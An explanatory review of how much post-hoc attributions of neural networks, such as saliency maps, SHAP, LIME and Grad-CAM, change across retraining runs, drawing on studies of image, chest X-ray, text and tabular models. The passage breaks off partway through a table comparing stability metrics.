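# Can post-hoc explanations of neural networks be trusted when training is random?

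## What does a post-hoc explanation claim, and about what?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the function's outputs match the labels in a set of examples. Even if the finished network classifies images accurately, its users may not know why it gave a particular image a particular label. A post-hoc explanation is meant to show why a model produced a given output, and is computed after training without changing the model. The best-known kind is the saliency map, which colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the output.

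Training usually starts from random weights, and it goes through the examples in shuffled order, so a second run on the same data produces a different network. That network may be just as accurate as the first, but its saliency map for the same image may highlight different parts of the image. Whether this is a problem depends on what the reader took the first map to show.

Suppose a laboratory trains a network on microscope images of tumour tissue to predict which patients will respond to a drug. For one patient, the network predicts a response, and the saliency map highlights a band of cells along the tumour's edge. A pathologist could conclude that this network relies on the band, that networks trained this way generally rely on it, or that the band is related to how tumours respond to the drug. People move between these conclusions without noticing, but each needs its own evidence.

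### How the common methods compute an attribution

The word "explanation" can refer to many things, including a list of similar cases or a description of what would have changed the outcome. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the narrower term "attribution" for a vector of numbers, one per input feature, that divides the credit for a single prediction among the features. A saliency map, for example, is an attribution in which the features are pixels.

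Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution for an input $x$ relative to a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of anything interesting, such as an all-black image. They reason that people who blame an event on a cause have in mind what would have happened without that cause.

The simplest method is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the size of each pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score $S_c$ for class $c$, and the coefficients of that function are the derivatives

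$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The saliency map displays their absolute values. A bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot.

"Tiny" causes trouble. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gradient gives no credit to the only variable there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

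$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

Here $F$ is the network's output, $\partial_i F$ is its derivative with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. The two are equal because the Integrated Gradients of all the features always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

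SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image $n$ times, compute a gradient map $M_c$ for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, turns its input into stacks of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and weight each one by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ positions:

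$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The resulting heatmap is the same size as the feature maps, 14 by 14 cells in some common networks, and software then stretches it over the image. It can show the tumour's edge but not a single nucleus.

The remaining methods need no gradients, only the ability to run the network on altered inputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced occlusion for this kind of network. Occlusion slides a grey square over the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. The attribution of a patch is $f(x)$ minus $f(x \text{ with the patch covered})$.

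LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one with few terms, to the network's outputs, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

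Here $\mathcal L$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates the network $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the image, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of the selected $g$ are the attribution.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and the other features take reference values. With $d$ features in the full set $N$, feature $i$ receives

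$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. Computing it exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is infeasible for images, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP estimate it from a random sample of feature sets.

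These methods can give different explanations of the same function even when nothing is random. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each variable half the credit. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input. Changing the method can also change the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients credits only $x_1$, while the Shapley rule gives each variable half. None of these attributions is a mistake, because they are answers to different questions about the function. Measuring how retraining changes an explanation therefore requires keeping the method and its settings fixed.

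### Training as a random function

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, supply a compact way to write down what retraining changes. They treat training as a function $T$ that turns initial weights $\theta_0$ and a dataset $D$ into final weights $\theta$, where chance determines both $\theta_0$ and some of what $T$ does. With those other random choices written separately as $r$,

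$$\theta = T(\theta_0, D, r).$$

An explanation method $S$ takes the trained network $f_\theta$ and an input $x$ and returns an attribution $S(f_\theta, x)$, such as a saliency map. Because $\theta$ depends on random draws during training, the saliency map of a fixed slide $x$ is a random variable. It has a mean and a spread over training runs, and the pathologist sees only one draw.

A toy case makes this concrete. Reduce each slide to two measurements, the darkness of the cell nuclei ($x_1$) and how tightly the cells are packed ($x_2$), and suppose that in every slide in the dataset the two happen to be equal. Suppose also that the correct response score equals their common value. The "network" is a single linear unit, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Any pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, nudges each weight in the direction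 that lowers the error, and because the two measurements are always equal it moves both weights by the same amount. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ therefore never changes during training. Starting weights of $(0.6, 0.2)$ end at $(0.7, 0.3)$, and starting weights of $(0.1, 0.5)$ end at $(0.3, 0.7)$. The two models give identical predictions on every slide in the dataset, and their input gradients rank the two measurements in opposite orders. (The set of all models in a class that do about as well as the best one has a name, the Rashomon set.)

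Attribution methods that depend only on a network's input-output behaviour can still give the two toy models different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues require such methods to satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get equal attributions, however different their weights. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement. But the toy models are different functions that agree only where $x_1 = x_2$, so the requirement does not apply to them. Woerl and colleagues make the general point that initialization influences which function a network learns.

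Training randomness is everything that makes two runs of the same training script differ: initial weights, the order of the examples, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and small differences in hardware arithmetic. For example, a laboratory that runs the script on Monday and again on Tuesday ends up with two different networks.

Explainer randomness comes from the explanation method's own sampling while the network stays fixed. Someone who runs LIME twice on the same network and slide may get slightly different rankings of the patches, because LIME greyed out different random subsets. SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP also sample randomly, but the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion don't, at least in their standard forms. Drawing more samples reduces explainer randomness but takes more computing time, and it doesn't reduce training randomness. A comparison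 of LIME maps from two retrained networks mixes the two sources unless the number of samples is large enough to make explainer randomness negligible.

Inference randomness is variation in a fixed network's output for a fixed input. For example, a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question because the software picks each word at random, with some words more likely to be picked than others. Image classifiers don't pick their outputs at random, but parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last digits of a score. When the output varies, anyone giving an explanation has to specify which output it explains.

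### Three claims about one highlighted region

Back to the band of cells at the tumour's edge.

A claim about the network is a statement about what one trained network does. Here, the claim is that the "will respond" score Monday's network gives this slide depends on the pixels in the band, so different pixels there would have produced a different score. That claim would still hold if Tuesday's network ignored the band.

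A claim about the training procedure is about what networks trained with this procedure on this dataset typically do. For example, one might claim that networks the laboratory's script produces from these slides usually give weight to the band. Monday's network is a sample of one, so the obvious way to support the claim is to train more networks. The claim is also specific to the dataset. Woerl and colleagues hold $D$ fixed in their analysis, but they note that data sampling may also deserve to be treated as a source of unwanted variation.

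A claim about the world is a claim about the process that produced the data. A weak version is that, in patients generally, tissue at the tumour's edge carries information about drug response. A stronger version is that the cells there help cause the response. A highlighted region falls well short of establishing this causal claim, if only because there may be a confounder, a common cause that makes the tissue and the response vary together even though neither causes the other.

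The same explanation can be true as one of these claims and false as another. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case of data leakage in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. A good explanation of a model built on such data would list the ID number as a reason for the prediction. This would be correct as a claim about the network, and useful because it exposes a defective model. It would probably also be correct about the training procedure, because every retrained network could use the same shortcut, but it would be plainly false as a claim about the disease.

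An accurate explanation of a model can also mislead about the world. In the toy case, suppose that only the darkness of the nuclei affects drug response. The model with weights $(0.3, 0.7)$ still relies mostly on how tightly the cells are packed, so a correct report of its weights puts the wrong measurement first for anyone interested in tumours. Averaging over many runs doesn't fix this. If the two initial weights come from the same distribution, the mean attribution is a half for each measurement, which accurately describes the training procedure but doesn't show which measurement affects drug response.

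Which claim a user needs depends on their purpose. An auditor checking whether a deployed classifier relies on leaked or unfair information needs the claim about that network, and has no use for an average over networks that nobody deployed. Woerl and colleagues instead consider a researcher who trains a classifier only in the hope that an attribution will show which features of the tissue predict the outcome. They call the initial weights and the architecture extrinsic for this researcher, because both influence the attribution map but have no connection to the biology.

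### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the explained network computes. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that only a complete description of the model can be completely faithful, so they settle for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the input. LIME's $\mathcal L$ directly measures how far the explanation falls short of this match. Local fidelity is limited because features that matter for one slide may be unimportant across slides in general, and vice versa.

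Faithfulness is hard to judge by eye. If a map highlights an empty corner of the slide, the method may have failed, or the network may depend on that corner. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no empirical test that could separate the model's errors from the method's. A clean-looking map is not strong evidence of faithfulness either. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckle in a gradient map might be accurate, because pixels scattered across the image might be central to the network's decision. If so, a smoother map would be less faithful, even though it would be easier to look at.

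Stability across retraining is how similar a method's explanations of the same input are across networks trained in separate runs of the same procedure. It's a property of the training procedure and the explanation method together, so it can't be measured from a single network.

A faithful explanation can be unstable. In the toy case, the input gradient is as faithful as an explanation can be, because the two weights completely describe the model, yet its ranking reverses from one run to the next. The models differ, so the same explanation for both would be wrong about at least one of them.

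A stable explanation can be unfaithful. A method that ignored the network and traced the outlines in the image would return the same map for every network, and the map would contain no information about any of them. According to Sarpong and Commey, guided backpropagation comes close to this in practice, because its maps are largely insensitive to the weights. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

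When networks from two training runs give different maps for the same slide, either the networks use the slide differently or the method has exaggerated a trivial difference between them. Finding out which requires testing the networks themselves, not just comparing their maps.

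## How much do saliency maps change when an image network is retrained?

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks of the same design in each setting and compared their saliency maps for the same image.

They used three standard convolutional designs, VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101, each named with its number of layers. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail-sized pictures of animals and vehicles, and from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the much larger ImageNet collection, at 128 by 128 pixels. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette all had similar accuracy, between 87.4% and 89.1% on images held back from training.

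Their saliency maps were much less alike. For one picture of a golf ball, the input gradients of individual networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped. Woerl and colleagues chose this example because the maps varied so much, so it doesn't show how much maps usually differ.

### A signal-to-noise ratio for maps

For every pixel, they computed the mean attribution over the 30 networks and the standard deviation around that mean. Collecting these values over all pixels gives two vectors, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the first divided by the length of the second:

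$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}, \qquad \lVert x\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

At an SNR of 1, the part of the map that the networks share is as large as the part that changes from run to run. Below 1, the changing part is larger.

The table gives the average SNRs that Woerl and colleagues report for Imagenette. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on an image with its activity on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the pixels. The SmoothGrad row reports results for averaged Integrated Gradients maps, not averaged plain gradients. The last column is a rough calculation from the ResNet18 values and doesn't appear in their paper.

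| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Rough similarity of two ResNet18 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, lower layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.58 |
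| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 0.85 |

Only Grad-CAM scores above 1. For the input gradient on ResNet18, the noise is about 70% larger than the signal. The CIFAR-10 results look similar, with input gradients between 0.435 and 0.555, but even top-layer Grad-CAM scores only 0.816 there on VGG19. Woerl and colleagues used the whole validation set for most methods, a tenth of it for Integrated Gradients, and 50 images for LIME and SmoothGrad, which take longer to compute.

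The similarity column answers a more practical question: if two laboratories each train one network, how alike should they expect their maps to be? Write the two maps as $A = \mu + \varepsilon$ and $B = \mu + \varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent deviations from the mean. Their cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for maps that differ only in overall brightness and 0 for maps with nothing in common. On average the deviations cancel out of the dot product, which leaves $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, while the squared length of each map averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$. So

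$$\text{expected similarity} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}.$$

This is approximate, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of two averages, and because each published SNR is an average over many images. The same fraction gives the share of a map's squared size that comes from the common mean. For the input gradient, that share is about a quarter, so by this measure the other three quarters is specific to the training run.

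These figures are slightly too high for the weakest methods. The mean of 30 maps still contains some noise, so even maps of pure noise would have an SNR of about $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$. Subtracting this noise lowers the expected similarity from 0.26 to about 0.24 for the input gradient and from 0.13 to about 0.10 for SHAP.

### How to read the high score for Grad-CAM

Explanations with an expected similarity of about 0.85 can still disagree about which input matters more. In the toy tumour models, suppose half of all training runs end with the weights $(0.7, 0.3)$ on the two measurements and half with $(0.3, 0.7)$. The mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and both standard deviations are 0.2, so the SNR is 2.5 and the expected similarity is 0.86. By this measure, the toy explanations are more stable than top-layer Grad-CAM on ResNet18, even though any two runs have a 50% chance of disagreeing about which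 measurement matters more.

This happens because the toy weights are all positive and can't cancel, so their mean stays large however much the networks disagree. If every cell of a map were a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated from one network to the next, the SNR would be 1.73 and the expected similarity 0.75. Standard Grad-CAM discards negative values, whereas input gradients can have either sign and cancel in the mean when networks disagree. Comparing the two methods by SNR therefore favours Grad-CAM.

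Grad-CAM maps also have less room to vary because they are coarse. ResNet18 shrinks an image by a factor of 32 in each direction before its last layer, so the top-layer map for a 128-pixel image is a four-by-four grid. The map can't show differences between networks in the detail within a cell. The stability is still real, and Woerl and colleagues recommend top-layer Grad-CAM to people who lack the resources to train many networks. But they caution that even these maps sometimes differ enough between runs to suggest different interpretations.

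The SNR also can't distinguish harmless speckle from a highlighted region that moves, so Woerl and colleagues also computed the structural similarity index, which approximates how alike two images look to a person. On the four example images where they compared the two measures, the methods ranked in roughly the same order on both, though LIME did somewhat worse on structural similarity. They also looked through maps from many networks and concluded that the variation comes partly from background noise and partly from different networks focusing on different features of the same class. The second kind of variation matters more to the pathologist because it changes which tissue she looks at.

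SHAP's last place in the table does not show that it is a bad method. Woerl and colleagues point out that a method that is very specific about the features a network exploits could, for that reason, make differences between networks more visible. They don't separate out randomness in the explanation methods themselves, which may account for some of the spread for LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP.

### What makes maps vary more or less

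Woerl and colleagues had trained their networks with a fast schedule, which they worried might have caused the noise. They trained another 30 ResNet18 networks with slower, plain gradient descent, and the SNR for the input gradient rose from 0.589 to 0.79. They call the two values similar, though the expected similarity rises from 0.26 to 0.38. The training method therefore seems to matter somewhat, but the fast schedule clearly isn't the only source of the noise. Swapping one common normalisation layer for another barely changed the SNR (0.694 against 0.702). Fixing the initial weights reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

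To study the shape of the network, they switched to FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing that is easy enough to allow hundreds of training runs. They started with one convolutional layer followed by a linear classifier, then varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters (the pattern detectors in a layer) from 4 to 128. They also switched the nonlinear parts, ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood), on and off. They trained 20 networks for each combination.

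Gradients were more stable in wider networks and less stable in deeper ones. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) grew roughly with the square root of the width, as one would expect if a wide layer averages over many partly independent paths through the network. Nonlinearity had by far the largest effect. Adding either ReLU or max-pooling sharply reduced the SNR.

Networks were most stable when training was a convex problem, meaning that the error has a single minimum and every run heads towards it. Even among these networks, greater width increased stability slightly. Woerl and colleagues suggest that training had stopped just short of the minimum, so the starting point still had a small effect on the result.

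The rule about depth doesn't hold for every attribution method, though, and which architecture has the most stable explanations depends on the method. In the Imagenette results, ResNet101 has the noisiest input gradients of the three designs but the most stable top-layer Grad-CAM maps. The order for DeepLIFT is the reverse of the order for top-layer Grad-CAM, with VGG19 the most stable and ResNet101 the least.

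### Stability of the network, or of the method?

Elangovan and Ting (2026) generalize this observation in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They compare claiming stability without naming an attribution method to claiming statistical significance without naming a test. Their evidence comes from three convolutional networks that classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity.

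The saliency maps came from two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM gives each position in a feature map its own gradient weight, and Grad-CAM++ builds its weights from higher-order derivatives. The overlap between two maps of the same X-ray is the area where both exceed a fixed threshold, divided by the area where at least one does. An overlap of 1 means that the highlighted regions are identical.

With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the highest average overlap at 0.777, followed by DenseNet201 at 0.699 and ResNet50V2 at 0.519. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the highest at 0.690, followed by InceptionV3 at 0.643 and ResNet50V2 at 0.383.

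Elangovan and Ting, however, compared maps from a single training run of each network, taken after 8 and 19 passes through the training data. All three networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet. Only the final classification layer learned for the first ten passes, and after that the other layers did too. The overlap therefore measures how much fine-tuning changes a map. A map could change a lot during fine-tuning and still end up the same on every run, or change little and end up slightly different each time. Elangovan and Ting report no repeated runs with different random seeds (the numbers that set a computer's random choices), so their figures don't measure stability across retraining.

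The reversal is also weaker than it looks. Only the top two networks swap places, and Elangovan and Ting's statistical tests show a negligible LayerCAM difference between them. Their main averages give extra weight to rare diseases, so tuberculosis accounts for more than half of each average, with only 141 of the 3,354 test images. Within individual classes, the order of the two networks changes between methods only for pneumonia. Under both methods, DenseNet201 has the higher overlap for normal lungs and COVID-19, and InceptionV3 has the higher overlap for tuberculosis and lung opacity.

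The thesis is probably still right. Woerl and colleagues' Imagenette results are better evidence for it, because those networks came from separate training runs and the order of all three reverses.

### Can a classifier tell two networks apart by their maps?

The main evidence on retrained chest X-ray networks comes from *Agree to Disagree* (Watson et al., 2022), by a group at Durham University. The group trained networks with identical architectures on handwritten digits and on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays. They changed only the random seed, the order of the training examples and dropout, none of which has any bearing on the medical question.

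Their measure works quite differently from an SNR. Take two trained networks and compute explanations from both for many inputs. Then train a simple classifier to guess which of the two networks an explanation came from. If the classifier is right a fraction $M$ of the time, the separability of networks $a$ and $b$ is

$$S_{(a,b)} = 2\,\lvert M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\rvert.$$

A classifier that guesses at random has $M = 0.5$ and a separability of 0, while a perfect classifier has a separability of 1. Explanation consistency is 1 minus the average separability over all pairs of networks.

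On the chest X-rays, consistency averaged about 33%, which corresponds to a classifier that identifies the right network about 83% of the time. Kernel methods, an older family of models that make predictions by comparing a new example with the training examples, scored 94%, which corresponds to a classifier barely better than chance. This fits the FashionMNIST results, because training a standard kernel method is also a convex problem with one valley.

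In a later study from the group, *Learning How to MIMIC*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2023) used a smaller set of 1,083 chest X-rays with recordings of where a radiologist looked. They trained each design with ten random seeds and computed Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer. The baseline design had a consistency of 0.1785, so a classifier could identify the right network about 91% of the time. The maps were distinguishable even though these networks all started from the same encoder (the part that extracts features from the image), which had already been trained on other images.

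The supplement to *Learning How to MIMIC* scores each of the ten baseline networks on how far its maps diverge from the radiologist's gaze, with 0 being a perfect match. One network had an accuracy of 73.81% and a divergence of 4.3, while another had an accuracy of 73.69% and a divergence of 14.1. A hospital that chose between these two on accuracy would in effect be choosing at random between maps fairly close to a radiologist's gaze and maps very far from it.

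The most accurate of the ten networks, at 75.55%, produced the maps that diverged most from the radiologist's gaze. This is weak evidence, because the test set has only about 200 images and a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy could easily be due to chance. A map can also match the radiologist's gaze without being faithful to how the network made its prediction.

The same measure can give very different results for different tasks. In *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) applied it to six tasks that used tables of numbers instead of images, mostly health records. For each task, they trained ten networks with different seeds and another ten with different orders of the training examples, and explained them with SHAP. Consistency ranged from 0.024, for predicting deaths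 among intensive-care patients, to 0.586, for detecting patients with raised blood sugar.

Accurate networks didn't always have consistent explanations. When classifying the type of DNA from how often an organism uses each codon, the networks averaged 99.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but their consistency was only 0.343. Watson and colleagues also used a second measure, based on a statistical distance between two networks' sets of explanations. It ranged from 0.155 to 0.517 across the six tasks, with intensive care and blood sugar again at the two ends.

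These numbers can understate or overstate how closely two networks' maps agree. The classifier can use any systematic difference to tell the maps apart, however trivial. If one network's maps were exact copies of another's with a faint extra dot in one corner, the classifier would learn to detect the dot and score perfectly. Consistency would be 0, even though a doctor would call the maps identical. Conversely, suppose one network highlights the left lung for half the patients and the right lung for the rest, and a second network does the reverse. The two collections contain the same mixture of maps, so the classifier can't tell them apart and consistency is 1, even though the networks highlight opposite lungs for every patient.

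A consistency of 0.18 shows that retraining changes the maps in a recognisable way, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. It is also on a different scale from the expected similarity of 0.26, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. The gaze scores are more informative here, because a faint dot is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in divergence between equally accurate networks.

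Watson and colleagues at Durham also tried to reduce the variation during training. They trained several networks side by side, penalised them whenever a classifier could tell their explanations apart, and averaged their outputs. On the chest X-rays, this raised consistency from 0.1785 to 0.5333 and slightly improved accuracy. In the blood-sugar task, consistency rose from 0.586 to 0.937, but accuracy fell sharply, from 83% to 72%. Watson and colleagues argue that features on which all the networks agree are more likely to be causes of the outcome. This argument is weak when the training penalty forces the agreement, because networks can agree on a shortcut as easily as on a cause.

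### Variation that disappears in the aggregate

Individual maps can vary while a summary over many images stays stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses attributions to find image regions where a network may be relying on a shortcut. It scores regions of the image, such as the cells of a 16 by 16 grid, and examines how the scores of different models correlate, rather than interpreting maps one at a time.

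The paper takes as given that attribution maps vary with the training seed, and tests whether its correlations do too. With two convolutional designs, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, the main correlations stayed highly stable across several seeds, and a third kind was slightly less stable. This stability helps in judging whether a training procedure tends to produce networks that rely on the wrong part of an image, but it is less helpful to a patient who wants to know what one network relied on in one scan.

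### Vision transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let each patch use information from every other. Woerl and colleagues say that vision transformers still need to be studied, as do attribution methods based on masking or attention. In a first trial, one masking method seemed less sensitive to training randomness. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that retrains a vision transformer several times and compares the maps.

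Some recent papers report the stability of attributions on transformers, but they vary something other than the training run, so their results don't show how much retraining would change a map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attribution methods on eight networks and presents its instability scores as differences between architectures. Grad-CAM++ scores 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on the transformer ViT-B/16 (lower is steadier). Attention Rollout scores 0.090 on the same transformer, but its maps are nearly flat and pick out no particular region. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) tests whether a transformer's map stays consistent when the image is flipped left to right. Changing the training objective nearly doubles the stability score on ViT-B/16, from 0.14 to 0.27.

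Gradient stability in large transformers is also hard to predict from the convolutional results. In the FashionMNIST experiments, width made gradients more stable, but depth and strong nonlinearity made them less stable, and large transformers have all three. Watson and colleagues tried vision transformers on their chest X-rays, but 1,083 images were too few for the transformers to match the baseline's accuracy, and the paper omits the results.

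## Do explanations of text and tabular models change as much?

In a text classifier the features are words, and an attribution gives each word a score. This makes it easy to compare two networks by listing the words that mattered most for each and counting the words on both lists.

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained each network ten times, changing only the random seed, on tasks such as judging film reviews and detecting diabetes from hospital notes. On average, 40–60% of the most important units of text differed between seeds.

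The networks were small convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Both had an attention layer, which gives each word a weight before combining the words into a prediction. In most of the results, those weights are the explanation. They aren't strictly post-hoc, because the network computes them while making its prediction. But input gradients and LIME, which are post-hoc, were similarly unstable on the two datasets where each was tried.

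Madhyastha and Jain compared two networks by taking the top 20% of words for each and computing the Jaccard distance, the share of all listed words that appear on only one list. This measure makes disagreement look large. If two lists of ten words have seven in common, the distance is 6/13, or 46%, although only three words on each list differ. If the 40–60% figure is a Jaccard distance, as seems likely, then between 25% and 43% of one network's top words are missing from the other's list. Two random lists would have a distance of about 89%, so the networks agreed far more than they would by chance.

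Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in the networks' accuracy. On the diabetes notes, where attention was especially unstable, the accuracy of the ten convolutional networks had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

Madhyastha and Jain reduced the instability by averaging a network's weights over every step of its training. For the convolutional networks, this cut the spread in accuracy by 72% on average, and on one dataset it cut the divergence between attention weights by about 60%. But average accuracy on the diabetes notes fell from 87.4% to 85.9%, and greater consistency between networks doesn't show that the words they now highlight are better explanations.

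### Two hundred versions of one language model

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) ruled out differences in accuracy much more carefully. They started with CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights that had already learned from a large body of text. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to distinguish opinion pieces from news reports on the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF.

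They did this 200 times on the same 8,000 articles. Every run started from the same pretrained model. The seed determined only the order of the articles, dropout, and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of the model.

Bogaert and colleagues then kept the 100 most accurate networks, which scored between 95.4% and 96.6%. The difference between the best and the worst was not statistically significant on a test set of 1,000 articles. They compared explanations only for texts that all the networks classified the same way, so neither accuracy nor the prediction gave any reason to prefer one network's explanation.

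The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every word has its own score. For two news passages of about 50 words each, Bogaert and colleagues measured the correlation between different networks' word scores. A correlation of 1 means the networks produce the same pattern of scores, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

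The correlation was 0.15 for one passage and 0.42 for the other. The confidence intervals, 0.07 to 0.23 and 0.35 to 0.49, don't overlap, so stability depends on the text as well as on the training procedure. Keeping only the 50 most accurate networks raised the correlations to 0.18 and 0.47, but these increases are within the margin of error.

In one example, three of the networks correctly classified a passage about a parliamentary motion as news. Two of them gave the most weight to commas, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third gave it to nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader who saw only one of these explanations would probably conclude that the classifier relies on style if it came from either of the first two networks, and on subject matter if it came from the third.

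For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, on 19 linguistic features such as the proportion of adjectives. Its training always reaches the same solution, so its explanations never change, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

The researchers then looked for words that ranked among the top hundred in at least five of ten CamemBERT networks, and used patterns in those words to design nine more features. On articles from a different newspaper, *Le Soir*, the extra features raised the simple model's accuracy from 76.8% to 80.6%, while the best CamemBERT network scored 90.5%. This suggests that words that recur across seeds can carry real information about the genre, even though any one network's explanation is an unreliable guide. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the features by hand and didn't test nine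 features chosen without the explanations.

### An objection to the signal-to-noise ratio

Some of the same researchers later argued that a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a poor way to measure this kind of variation. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, define the SNR a little differently from Woerl and colleagues. If $a_{s,w}$ is the relevance that the network with seed $s$ gives to word $w$, their version is

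$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathrm{E}_s[a_{s,w}]\big)}{\mathrm{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(a_{s,w})\big]}.$$

The numerator measures how much the average explanation varies from word to word, and the denominator measures how much the score of a typical word varies from network to network.

Both versions of the SNR use only the mean and spread of each word's score, so they don't capture which scores occur together in the same network. The invented scores below, modelled on the group's examples, show why this matters.

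| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, network A | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Case 1, network B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
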